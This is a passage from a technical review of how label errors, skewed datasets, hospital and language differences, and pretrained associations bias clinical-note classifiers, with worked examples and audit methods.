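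Enich and colleagues interviewed 18 physicians about these patterns. Some physicians never ask about housing, and others learn that a patient is homeless but don't write it down. Others mention it in the note without entering the Z code for it, or enter a code that the billing department leaves off the claim. One physician, who saw no clear reason to enter the code, said, "I just don't stick the Z code in there". When the note mentions homelessness but the claim has no code, a developer who takes labels from claims gets a note that clearly describes homelessness but is labelled "no housing problem". Fine-tuning on many such notes teaches a classifier to ignore descriptions of homelessness.

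Very sick patients are another group whose social needs often go uncoded. In *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025) studied 7 million hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Only 2.1% had a code for any social problem, although the rate was 19.2% in stays for mental health problems or disability. Within the same hospital, the rate was 2.8% for patients with the fewest serious illnesses and 1.5% for those with the most, even though poor health and social problems usually go together. The researchers suspect that staff dealing with a medical crisis pay less attention to the patient's circumstances.

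The racial pattern varies. In the Medicare data, 2.9% of Black patients and 2.0% of White patients had a code. *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes* also found higher rates for non-White and Hispanic children, but could not tell whether these children had more needs or whether staff were more likely to record them. A group with a higher coding rate can still have more missed cases if the gap in needs is larger than the gap in codes. A developer therefore can't tell from coding rates alone which group has more needs missing from the labels.

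### Clinicians' diagnoses

Labels based on clinicians' recorded diagnoses avoid some of the problems of billing, but they depend on who gets tested. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can come and go, so doctors may miss it in patients they don't monitor. *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* compares racial differences in diagnosis in the general population with those among recent stroke patients, for whom guidelines call for heart monitoring. If a difference is smaller among the stroke patients, unequal testing is a likely reason.

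Psychiatric diagnoses are harder to check because no laboratory test can confirm them. In the United States, doctors diagnose schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Some researchers attribute part of the difference to doctors mistaking depression or the effects of trauma for schizophrenia.

Valentine, Lepow and colleagues investigated whether negative language in notes was linked to a patient's diagnosis in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2026). They studied 29,005 emergency patients, of whom 8,114 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder. The others had anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. They told Mistral 7B, a small LLM, to imagine being a patient reading their own record and to label each sentence negative, neutral or positive. They calculated the share of negative sentences in each patient's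 first emergency psychiatric note.

That share averaged 28% for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia and 22% for the others. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, income and other risk factors but not for language, Black patients had 10% higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis than White patients. When the researchers added negative language to the model, this difference was no longer statistically significant. But the new model also allowed the effect of negative language to vary by race, and the effect was larger for Black and Hispanic patients, so some of the racial difference may have shifted into this larger effect instead of disappearing.

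Mistral's own labels were only moderately accurate. Two of the researchers, one of them a physician, checked 30 sentences for each label:

| Mistral's label | Precision (PPV) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Neutral | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Positive | 1.00 | 0.43 |

About a fifth of the sentences that Mistral labelled negative were not negative, and it missed 30% of the sentences that were. The researchers used only the negative labels because the other two were less reliable. The sample was too small to show whether Mistral made more mistakes on notes about Black patients. Even a small difference could matter, because the average share of negative sentences was 24% for Black patients, about the same as for the whole sample.

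It is also unclear how much of the negative language reflects prejudice. Valentine and colleagues counted remarks about poor insight, poor judgement and neglected self-care as negative, but these can accurately describe schizophrenia. They argue that severe symptoms are less likely to explain the link because Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit sentences, such as those about assault. This argument is weak because fewer than 1% of sentences lacked a usable label at first, and refusals were only some of those.

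In the study's records, negative wording and schizophrenia tend to occur together, so a classifier trained on them could learn to treat a hostile tone as a symptom. The study doesn't establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong. But if the tone contributed to some misdiagnoses, a classifier that repeated them would be scored as correct when tested against those same diagnoses.

### Human annotators

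Developers can pay people to label notes instead of relying on codes or recorded diagnoses. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, using 800 notes on 770 cancer patients who had received radiotherapy in Boston. The annotators labelled each sentence for six social categories: employment, housing, transportation, parental status, relationship and social support. They also marked whether each circumstance was adverse, meaning it could create a need for help.

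Two annotators independently labelled 300 of the notes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 for any mention of a social circumstance and 0.76 for adverse ones. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The lower figure for adverse circumstances suggests that people find it easier to recognise a social circumstance than to judge whether it is a problem.

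The researchers fine-tuned BERT and several sizes of Flan-T5, a Google language model, on the labelled sentences. The best versions of Flan-T5 averaged an F1 score of about 0.7 across the categories. Privacy rules prevented the team from sending real notes to OpenAI's models, so they compared Flan-T5 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial sentences that people had checked. With ten examples in its prompt, GPT-4 was worse than Flan-T5 at finding any mention of a social circumstance (0.88 against 0.92) but better at finding adverse ones (0.90 against 0.86). These were the 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, so the comparison is a poor guide to current LLMs.

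The contrast with billing codes was much greater. In the test set, 48 patients had at least one adverse circumstance in their notes. The fine-tuned model identified 45 of them (93.8%), while billing codes identified one, which the paper reports as 2.0%.

Part of this contrast comes from the definition of "adverse", which included being single, divorced or widowed, or having a child under 18. By that definition, a married father with a secure job and a ten-year-old has an adverse circumstance, but his doctor has little reason to enter a code for it. The 93.8% measures agreement with the annotators, so it doesn't include needs that they overlooked or that nobody wrote down. The test set of 154 patients included only 8 Black patients and 1 Hispanic patient, too few to show whether the model worked equally well for them.

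Guevara and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on who the patient was. They had GPT-4 add a race or ethnicity and a gender to the artificial sentences, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower", and counted how often each classifier changed its answer:

| | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Any social circumstance | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse circumstance | 9.9% | 18.2% |

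Both differences between the models were statistically significant. In the task of finding any social circumstance, ChatGPT also changed its answer more often when the added description was female than when it was male. No other difference between the added descriptions was significant, though the numbers were small. Answers were least stable for sentences about social support, where ChatGPT changed 27 of 48.

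This kind of test compares a model's answers only with each other, so wrong labels can't distort the result. But the original sentences mentioned no race, and adding any words might change some answers. The percentages therefore show that the models were sensitive to the added descriptions, not that they treated one group worse than another.

Annotators' own backgrounds can influence labels too. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that demographic factors accounted for nearly 8% of the variation in how people labelled sexism in social media posts. The effect may be smaller for many clinical labels, such as whether a note lists a patient's employer, because they are less open to opinion. It could be just as large for a label such as "difficult patient".

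Many researchers don't have clinicians label their data. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 studies that used language models to detect mental health conditions, mostly from social media posts. In 137 of them, the researchers used their own labelling method or didn't explain how they labelled the data. The researchers specified that trained clinicians had provided the labels in only 17 studies, and they questioned whether their proxy for the condition was valid in 38.

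One widely used dataset labels Reddit users as depressed if they wrote something like "I was diagnosed with depression", but not if they wrote "I think I have depression". The comparison group includes some people who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis. People who can't afford or reach a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis to mention, so the labels probably miss depression more often among them.

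### Labels and examples written by another model

An LLM can label notes far more cheaply than people can, or write artificial examples of circumstances that real notes rarely mention. Guevara and colleagues had only 20 sentences about housing among the nearly 30,000 in their training set, so they added 1,800 sentences generated by GPT-3.5. The added sentences greatly improved the smaller Flan-T5 models but made BERT worse.

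The team used these sentences for training without checking them, to find out whether the process could work without human labour. They checked another 538 artificial sentences for testing, and 58 of these (11%) mentioned none of the social circumstances. If the training sentences were of similar quality, roughly a tenth of them had the wrong label.

Artificial examples can also be too easy to classify. Gabriel, Litake and colleagues (2024), in *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, had GPT-3.5 write sentences about homelessness and inserted them into existing clinical notes. An encoder classifier trained on these notes had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on other notes made in the same way. Its AUC on real notes was 0.58 at Beth Israel in Boston and 0.64 at the University of California, San Diego, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

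Adding 100 real Beth Israel notes to the training set raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.78. The smaller gain in San Diego suggests that the classifier had partly learned how staff in Boston write about homelessness. Such a classifier is most likely to miss patients whose situation a nurse describes in local or indirect terms, such as sleeping at a cousin's. If those terms are more common in one group's notes, training on the artificial examples will produce lower recall for that group, even though GPT-3.5 was never told anything about it.

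LLM labels do not always differ in accuracy between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared LLM labels with those of annotators from different demographic groups on three non-medical datasets. The LLM disagreed with individual annotators in roughly 15% to 39% of cases, but none of 21 tests found a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple testing. Because these were groups of annotators, the result doesn't show whether an LLM labels notes about different groups of patients equally well.

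### How definitions change the result

Even careful annotators will produce different labels if their instructions differ. Enich and colleagues cite survey estimates that 4.2% to 14% of Americans have ever been homeless and that 1.5% to 4.5% were homeless in the past year. A patient who "lost his flat in 2015 and now rents" counts as homeless under an "ever" definition but not under a "current" one. A classifier trained on "ever" labels would send social workers many people who no longer need housing. If past homelessness is more common in one group, that group will have more of these false alarms.

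Labels about behaviour raise a similar problem. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have stopped taking a medicine. In the first group, 80 refused it and 20 could not afford it. In the second, 40 refused it and 60 could not afford it. The size of the difference between the groups, and even its direction, depends on the category:

| Category | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the medicine | 100 | 100 |
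| Refused the medicine | 80 | 40 |
| Could not afford the medicine | 20 | 60 |

Notes often don't give the reason for a gap in treatment. If annotators assume that an unexplained gap is a refusal, they could mislabel up to 20 patients in the first group and 60 in the second. The classifier would then learn to label patients who can't afford treatment as uncooperative. The word "noncompliant" is stigmatizing because of the same assumption.

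The number of diagnosis codes a label requires can also introduce bias. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, a study at UCLA Health, compares definitions that require at least one code for a condition with definitions that require at least two. Requiring a second code removes some one-off errors, but it can also exclude people who have the illness and rarely see a doctor.

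### Checking the labels

The most direct check is to have clinicians re-label a random sample of notes from each patient group. They should not see the original label or the classifier's answer, which could influence them, and where possible they should not know the patient's group. Removing explicit mentions of race may be enough to hide it, since physicians in the study by Adam and colleagues identified patients' race from redacted notes little better than chance.

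The sample has to include patients without a code, because that is where the missed cases are. For each of 23 conditions, the UCLA researchers reviewed 40 charts of patients who had the relevant codes. They also searched 50 charts for conditions that had no code. If the codes contain no false alarms, an auditor can estimate the share of true cases they capture as

recall of the codes = *C* / (*C* + *m* × *U*)

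where *C* is the number of patients with a code, *U* is the number without one, and *m* is the share of re-labelled patients without a code who turn out to be true cases.

In the second group of the housing example, 100 patients have a code and 900 do not. Suppose clinicians re-label 90 of the 900 and find 10 true cases. That suggests about 100 missed cases and a recall of 50%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37% to 64%. For the first group, a sample of 84 with 4 true cases gives an estimated recall of 80%, with an interval of roughly 62% to 91%. Samples of this size are barely large enough to detect a 30-point gap.

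*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* warns against both accepting health record data at face value and discarding them as unusable. An analyst can avoid both by using error rates from a re-labelled sample to correct each group's count. But re-labelling has errors too. In the review of billing code accuracy, 44.6% of the studies had a high risk of bias in the standard they judged the codes against. Re-reading notes also can't recover needs that nobody recorded, so a hospital would have to ask patients about those.

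A second check is to measure agreement between annotators separately for each patient group, since a good overall figure can conceal confusion about one of them. Kappa needs care here because it depends on how common the category is. If *p*ₒ is the share of notes on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of notes in both groups. If each labels half of the first group's notes as cases, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. If each labels only 10% of the second group's notes as cases, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.72. Kappa differs even though raw agreement is the same, so an auditor should report both. High agreement also doesn't prove the labels are right, because two people who follow the same flawed instructions will make the same mistakes.

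Developers can also retrain the model on a second plausible label and compare which patients each version selects, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If the two versions perform about equally well but select very different shares of each group, the choice of label deserves as much scrutiny as the model.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a test that needs fewer resources and can be run before full training. They estimate how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each group's records, and look for a label that makes those amounts similar across groups. They tried this on 1,024 patients from a claims dataset, using the three labels Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor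 of about 1.4. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The test therefore favoured the same label as the earlier study while using only 3% of the available data. It would miss some biased labels. If staff left a random half of one group's cases uncoded, the coded cases would still resemble those in the other group, and only re-labelling would reveal the uncoded ones.

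## Which patients the data cover

A classifier can make more errors for patients from groups that are rare in its training data, even when the notes are accurate and the labels correct. This is because training reduces the average error over all the notes, and a small group has little effect on that average.

### How an average hides a small group

If a small group supplies a share *s* of the training notes, then

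average error = (1 − *s*) × error in the large group + *s* × error in the small group

When the small group's share, *s*, is 5%, cutting its error by 10 percentage points lowers the average error by 0.5 points. Cutting the large group's error by 0.6 points lowers the average slightly more. Training will therefore usually keep a pattern of wording that reduces errors for the large group, even if it causes errors for the small one.

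Suppose 1,000 patients in a training set lack secure housing, 950 of them from a large patient group and 50 from a small one. "Staying with family" usually describes a holiday or a recovery from surgery in the large group's notes, but in the small group's notes it usually means the patient has lost their home.

| Notes with "staying with family" | Large group | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
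| Housing problem | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| No housing problem | 905 | 5 | 910 |

A simple classifier that has to treat the phrase the same way in every note makes 910 errors if it counts the phrase as a housing problem and 115 if it doesn't. Training therefore teaches it to ignore the phrase. Trained on the small group alone, it would learn the opposite, with 5 errors instead of 20. If it finds every other case, its recall is 0.90 in the large group (855 of 950) and 0.60 in the small group (30 of 50). The overall recall is

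0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885

A developer who looks only at the overall recall of 0.885 cannot tell that the classifier misses two in five cases in the small group. The developer also has little incentive to fix the problem, because raising the small group's recall to 0.90 would raise the overall figure by only 0.015. A larger model could use the surrounding words to tell the phrase's two meanings apart, but only 25 of the notes with the phrase come from the small group.

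Reporting recall separately by sex and by age may hide gaps between groups defined by both. Suppose young men, young women, older men and older women have equal numbers of cases. If recall is 0.90 for young men and older women but 0.70 for young women and older men, it is 0.80 for men, women, the young and the old. An auditor would see the gap only by reporting recall for each combination of age and sex.

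### Patients with fewer notes

Some groups are underrepresented in the data because they receive less care. According to *Bias in medical AI*, low-income patients get fewer diagnostic tests and medicines for certain chronic diseases and more often get care at several institutions. American providers often don't link their records, so a hospital's researchers can't see care given elsewhere, according to *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a 2024 review, reports that some people avoid care because they distrust the health system.

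A patient's problem is less likely to be recorded if the patient has fewer notes. If each note on a homeless patient has a 30% chance of mentioning homelessness, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* notes mentions it is 1 − 0.7^*k*. A patient with ten notes has a 97% chance of at least one mention, and a patient with two has a 51% chance. Even a classifier that labeled every note correctly would therefore miss about half of the homeless patients with two notes. Each patient with ten notes also contributes five times as many training examples as a patient with two, unless the developer corrects for it.

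Notes can also contain less information about some groups of patients than others. Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025), in *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, built a model that extracts 13 kinds of social information, such as work, housing and tobacco use, from notes at Nantes University Hospital. Patients born in France had an average of 5.45 social facts in their notes, and patients born abroad had 4.87. The comparison did not adjust for age or illness, so it doesn't establish that staff asked patients born abroad fewer questions.

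Researchers can narrow the data further when they choose which notes to use. The Nantes team started with about 207,000 consultation and hospital-stay reports and kept the 32,666 (about one in six) that had a social history section. They later annotated 400 complete notes on patients with tuberculosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Reading only the social history sections would have missed 18.5% of the social facts in those notes, mostly because some notes had no such section.

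### The reliance on one Boston hospital

For privacy reasons, most hospitals can't share their notes, so researchers depend on the few collections they can get. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, found 192 collections described as publicly available and obtained access to 91. The available collections covered nine languages and 14 countries, none of them in Africa or Oceania. Intensive care was the most common setting.

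MIMIC-III, one of the most widely used clinical datasets, has over 2 million notes and other records on more than 40,000 patients. All of them stayed in critical care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Efficiency at Scale* (2024). Many studies instead use i2b2, a series of shared datasets now called n2c2, but much of its text comes from another Boston hospital group.

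*Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, a 2022 review, found that a third of the studies it covered used MIMIC or i2b2 data and almost 90% used English text. Research on summarising notes is similarly concentrated. Of 30 studies in the 2025 review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, half concerned intensive care, 19 used American data and only four reported any patient demographics.

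MIMIC-III covers only people who have been critically ill, and it leaves out visits to family doctors and most outpatient care. *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing for chronic pain* points out that MIMIC-III's patients are largely White and that another common source, the records of American military veterans, covers mostly older men. The notes in MIMIC-III end in 2012, so they contain nothing about COVID-19 or drugs introduced since then.

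Shared data let other teams repeat an experiment and compare models on the same notes. But a good score on MIMIC-III is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a rural clinic, and it may not be a fair test of newer models. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), which uses MIMIC-III, warns that GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b may have been trained on it, since OpenAI does not disclose their training data. A model may score well partly because it has already processed the test notes. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, checked for this problem in their benchmark of 87 clinical tasks and found no sign of it in most.

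### What changes at another hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients, note templates and abbreviations. By 2020, researchers had often seen performance drop when they trained a model at one institution and tested it at another, according to the review *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*. Gabriel and colleagues' homelessness classifier, for example, did much worse in San Diego than in Boston.

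The drop can be just as large within one hospital group. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an encoder on about 162,000 admission notes from four New York hospitals to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They tested it on new patients from the second half of 2021, then fine-tuned a separate version for each hospital on that hospital's notes.

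| Hospital | Training notes | AUC, one model for all | AUC, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

At the smallest hospital, the shared model scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. It had scored 0.71 there on notes from the same years as its training data, so testing only on those notes would have badly misled the hospital. The 0.51 score is uncertain, because the hospital supplied only 2% of the training notes and probably supplied few test notes too.

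Local fine-tuning helped the two small hospitals, though a score of 0.57 is still poor. Enlarging their training sets with similar notes from the other hospitals improved results on patients from the training years but made them slightly worse on later patients.

The number of notes doesn't explain all the differences in performance. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of notes from the two largest hospitals, the model still worked better at one than at the other. Patients over 60 supplied about half of all the training notes, yet the AUC was 0.65 for them and 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 35. The lower AUC may partly reflect a harder task, since AUC measures how well a model ranks patients within a group, and many older patients are at high risk.

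The AUC was 0.73 for White patients and 0.72 for Black patients. It was highest for American Indian or Alaska Native patients (0.81) and lowest for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients (0.58), but both groups were very small, so chance could easily produce differences of that size.

In *Bias in Danish Medical Notes*, Parviz, Agius and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to identify severe infections in notes on patients with blood cancer (lymphoma, multiple myeloma or chronic lymphocytic leukaemia). A note counted as a case if the patient had a blood culture and intravenous antimicrobial treatment within two days of each other. The team trained each encoder on notes from two hospitals in eastern Denmark and tested it on notes from a third, repeating this until each hospital had been the test site.

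Notes on infected patients tended to be longer, so the model could easily use length as a clue. To prevent this, the researchers chose uninfected notes of similar length for training, and they tested the model on both length-matched and ordinary notes. They also trained a second version on data with equal numbers of men and women, of each cancer type, and of cases and non-cases. The table shows false positive rates on the length-matched notes.

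| Test hospital | Women | Men | Women, balanced training | Men, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herlev | 35.0% | 40.8% | 32.6% | 36.8% |
| Rigshospitalet | 25.3% | 31.8% | 20.3% | 26.4% |
| Roskilde | 24.0% | 26.6% | 16.7% | 19.8% |

The false positive rate varied more by hospital than by sex. Among men, it was 14 percentage points higher at Herlev than at Roskilde, while the largest gap between men and women at any one hospital was 6.5 points. The model missed similar shares of infections in men and women.

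Balancing the training data lowered the false positive rates, but most of the gap between the sexes remained. On ordinary notes, the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant. But the share of missed infections rose at two of the three hospitals, including Rigshospitalet, where it went from 9.0% to 13.5% for women and from 8.3% to 15.2% for men.

The model also raised more false alarms for patients with the two less common cancers. On ordinary notes, before balancing, the false positive rate was 19% to 21% for lymphoma, 26% to 32% for myeloma and 28% to 31% for leukaemia. Parviz and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against under-represented groups. Under-representation can't be the whole explanation, because women were also under-represented and had fewer false alarms than men. Notes on some cancers may discuss infection more often, even when the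 patient doesn't have a severe infection.

Changing the note template can affect a model's performance as much as changing the hospital. The Nantes model, trained only on social history sections, scored an F1 of 0.79 on those sections of the tuberculosis and sclerosis notes. It scored 0.40 on the complete notes, mainly because it marked social facts where there were none.

### Other languages

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, and a list made mainly for English may lack characters that other languages need. The Nantes team fine-tuned a version of Flan-T5 whose list did not include "ï", so when a note mentioned "cocaïne", the model wrote "cocane". The team's software then searched the note for the model's answer to locate the passage, but found no match because of the misspelling. This caused few errors, but they would repeatedly affect patients whose notes mention cocaine.

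Translating English notes is only a partial substitute for collecting notes in the local language. Bazoge and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 364 American social histories into French and corrected the results by hand. Their model identified broad categories almost as well as it did in the Nantes notes, but its F1 score for exact details fell from 0.48 to 0.39. They suspect the translations kept English word order, which their model had not been trained on.

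General LLMs also tend to do better in English. One task in BRIDGE is to determine whether a statement follows from a passage of clinical text. The task exists in English and in a full Russian translation, and all 95 LLMs that Wu and colleagues tested scored higher in English. The content was the same in both versions, so differences between patients or hospitals can't explain the gap, but flaws in the translation might.

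*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages, grouped by how much digital text exists in each. The models generally performed best in the languages with the most text, such as English and Chinese, and worst in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, which have the least. One test measured how often a model responded that it was unsure instead of giving a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so 91% of the time in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but only 25% of the time in the four languages with the least text. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

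In a test of gender stereotypes, models filled gaps in medical sentences and scored a point for each gender-neutral word. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in the languages with a middling amount of text, compared with 57% in those with the most and 53% in those with the least. Grammar may explain some of the difference, since some languages, such as Bengali, use the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

The results are only indirect evidence about clinical text classification, because CLINIC's questions are based on public health information and drug documents, not patient notes. Newer models may also do better. A test on real notes in Swahili or Hausa would be more informative, but the 2024 review of shared collections found none from Africa.

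### When the patient's group is unknown

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing which patients belong to each. French doctors don't usually record ethnicity, and data protection law restricts its use in research, so the Nantes team used country of birth. Country of birth doesn't identify people born in France to immigrant parents, who may face some of the same barriers as immigrants.

British Columbia's cancer registry doesn't record ethnicity. To check their classifier of tumour reports, Gondara and colleagues inferred ethnicity from patients' names with ethnicolr, a program built on US census data, Florida voter records and Wikipedia. It gave usable predictions for 11,576 of the 30,400 test reports, and 89% of those predictions were White. The other groups were so small that the researchers merged them into one. The classifier found 98% of the recordable tumours in both the White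 and non-White groups.

This makes a large overall difference between White and non-White patients less likely, but it provides little evidence about any particular community. If a tenth of the non-White cases came from a group with a recall of 0.80 and the classifier found every other non-White case, the combined recall would still be 0.98. The comparison also excludes 62% of the reports, and names that the program can't assign to a group may be more common in some communities than in others.

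Wrong guesses about ethnicity usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose recall is 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B. An auditor uses names to sort the true cases, and 10% of the people placed in A really belong to B, while 30% of those placed in B really belong to A. If the misplaced patients are otherwise typical of their groups, the auditor will measure

- recall in A: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.88
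- recall in B: 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.76

The measured gap is 0.12, although the true gap is 0.20.

The errors also vary by group. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, studied the names of American scientists. A common method assigns a race to a name only if a large enough share of people with that name, such as 90%, report that race. At that threshold, "Rodriguez" is classed as Hispanic (94%) and "Washington" as Black (92%), while "Lee", which is 44% Asian, 37% White and 17% Black, is excluded. Black and White Americans share many surnames, and White Americans are more numerous, so the method undercounts Black people and overcounts White people.

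Kozlowski and colleagues recommend using each name's racial probabilities directly and drawing conclusions only about groups, not individuals. To measure recall this way, one would count a missed case in a patient named Lee as 0.44 of a missed Asian case, 0.37 of a White one and 0.17 of a Black one. This avoids discarding people with ambiguous names, but it still mixes the groups, so it too will tend to understate a gap. It also can't show which language a patient speaks or whether they need an interpreter.

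Recorded race isn't always reliable either. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* examined the records of women who gave birth in Florida and found that errors were most common for Asian or Pacific Islander and Native American women, least common for Black women, and varied widely between hospitals. In Scotland, poor ethnicity records hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers, according to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*. The best remedy is to ask patients how they identify and which language they prefer, and to record when they decline to answer.

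### Describing the data and testing at a new site

A hospital considering a classifier built elsewhere needs to know whose notes it learned from. The developer should record:

- the hospitals, years, departments, languages and types of note
- how many patients and notes each selection step removed
- the number of patients, notes and true cases in each group, including combinations such as older women
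- how the developer determined each patient's group, and for how many patients it is unknown
- whether the model's earlier training could have included the test notes

Even a full description can't predict performance at a new hospital, as the New York and Danish results make clear. The hospital therefore has to run its own test before anyone acts on the classifier's output:

1. Collect recent notes from every department that will use the classifier, in their original form. Include notes that lack the expected sections.
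2. Have clinicians label a random sample from each patient group without seeing the classifier's answers. Small groups need extra notes, because a handful of true cases gives only a rough estimate of recall.
3. Run the classifier unchanged and calculate recall and the false positive rate for each group.
4. If a group's results are too poor, adjust the threshold or the prompt, or fine-tune the model on local notes. Then test it again on notes from later patients that played no part in the adjustment.
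5. Repeat the test when the hospital changes its templates, opens a new service or begins to treat a different population.

If a patient group has too few true cases to test the model on, the hospital can pool notes with similar hospitals or have staff keep reading that group's notes themselves.

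## Associations a model has learned, and how to find them

A classifier can also be biased by what its language model learned during pretraining, before it was trained to classify. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words, and any regularity in the text helps it do so. If "man" fills the gap in 60% of sentences of the form "50-year-old ___ with heroin addiction", the model's average error is smallest when it gives "man" a probability of 0.6. It learns that patients with prostate cancer are men in the same way. Pretraining does not distinguish patterns caused by biology from those caused by prejudice or by which patients the hospital happened to admit.

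In one example from *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) had SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, complete a sentence adapted from a hospital note. The sentence described a patient who became belligerent and violent, and the model had to fill in where the patient was sent. It predicted "hospital" for a White patient and "prison" for a Black one.

An encoder classifier inherits such links through the numbers *h* that its added layer weighs, and a prompted classifier inherits them through the LLM that picks the category. But a link inside a model may not change any patient's category, and most methods for finding links can't show whether it does.

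### Log-probability scores

The simplest method is to hide a word and read off the probabilities that the model gives to different replacements. These can mislead, because a model may favour "man" in every sentence, whatever the illness. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a score, proposed by Kurita and colleagues in 2019, that corrects for this:

1. Take a sentence with one place for the patient's gender and one for a condition, such as "this is a 50 yo ___ with a hx of heroin addiction" ("hx" means history).
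2. Hide only the gender word and read the probability *p* that the model gives to "man".
3. Hide the condition as well and read the probability of "man" again. This is *p*_prior, the model's preference before it has any information about the illness.
4. Calculate the score, log(*p* / *p*_prior).
5. Do the same for "woman", repeat with many sentences, and compare the two sets of scores.

Suppose the probability of "man" is 0.50 when heroin addiction is hidden and 0.60 when it is visible, while the probability of "woman" falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The scores are log(0.60 / 0.50) = 0.18 and log(0.30 / 0.40) = −0.29, so mentioning the addiction has shifted the model's predictions towards men.

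Zhang and colleagues trained SciBERT further on the MIMIC-III notes from Boston and scored it before and after on eight topics, using between 256 and 18,000 sentences for each. Before the extra training, the scores for men and women differed significantly on two topics, heart disease and mental illness. Afterwards they differed significantly on seven, all in favour of men. The table shows six of the topics after training, and only the difference for painkillers is not significant.

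| Topic | Score for men | Score for women | Men among patients whose notes mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.62 | −1.25 | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.21 | −0.87 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | 0.44 | −0.40 | 55.8% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | −0.64 | −1.36 | 51.9% |
| Mental illness | 0.08 | −0.26 | 48.4% |
| Painkillers | −0.08 | 0.11 | 56.9% |

Some of these differences are large. For HIV, the gap of 1.86 means that mentioning the disease multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about six.

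Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model absorbed the gender balance of the notes. This explanation fits HIV better than the other topics. Men made up about 56% of patients in the study's disease-prediction tasks, so the figures for diabetes and hypertension are roughly what one would expect if neither illness were linked to gender. Most of the patients with mental illness were women, yet the model still shifted towards men. Something else must contribute, perhaps the artificial test sentences or the way staff write about men's illnesses. The rise from two topics to seven may also be partly an artefact of clinical shorthand in the test sentences, such as "htn" for hypertension, which is rare in the scientific papers used to train SciBERT.

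The team then tested whether classifiers built on the clinical model worked equally well for different groups. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained classifiers on top of it for 57 tasks, which covered deaths in hospital and a range of diseases. They used billing codes as the disease labels.

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Gaps in the group's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 13 | 8 |
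| English speakers, compared with others | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 |

About 3 of 57 tasks would show a significant gap by chance, so the counts for White and Black patients are weak evidence on their own. The method also inflates the counts for ethnicity and insurance, because it compares each group with whichever other group differs from it most. Still, many of those gaps remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

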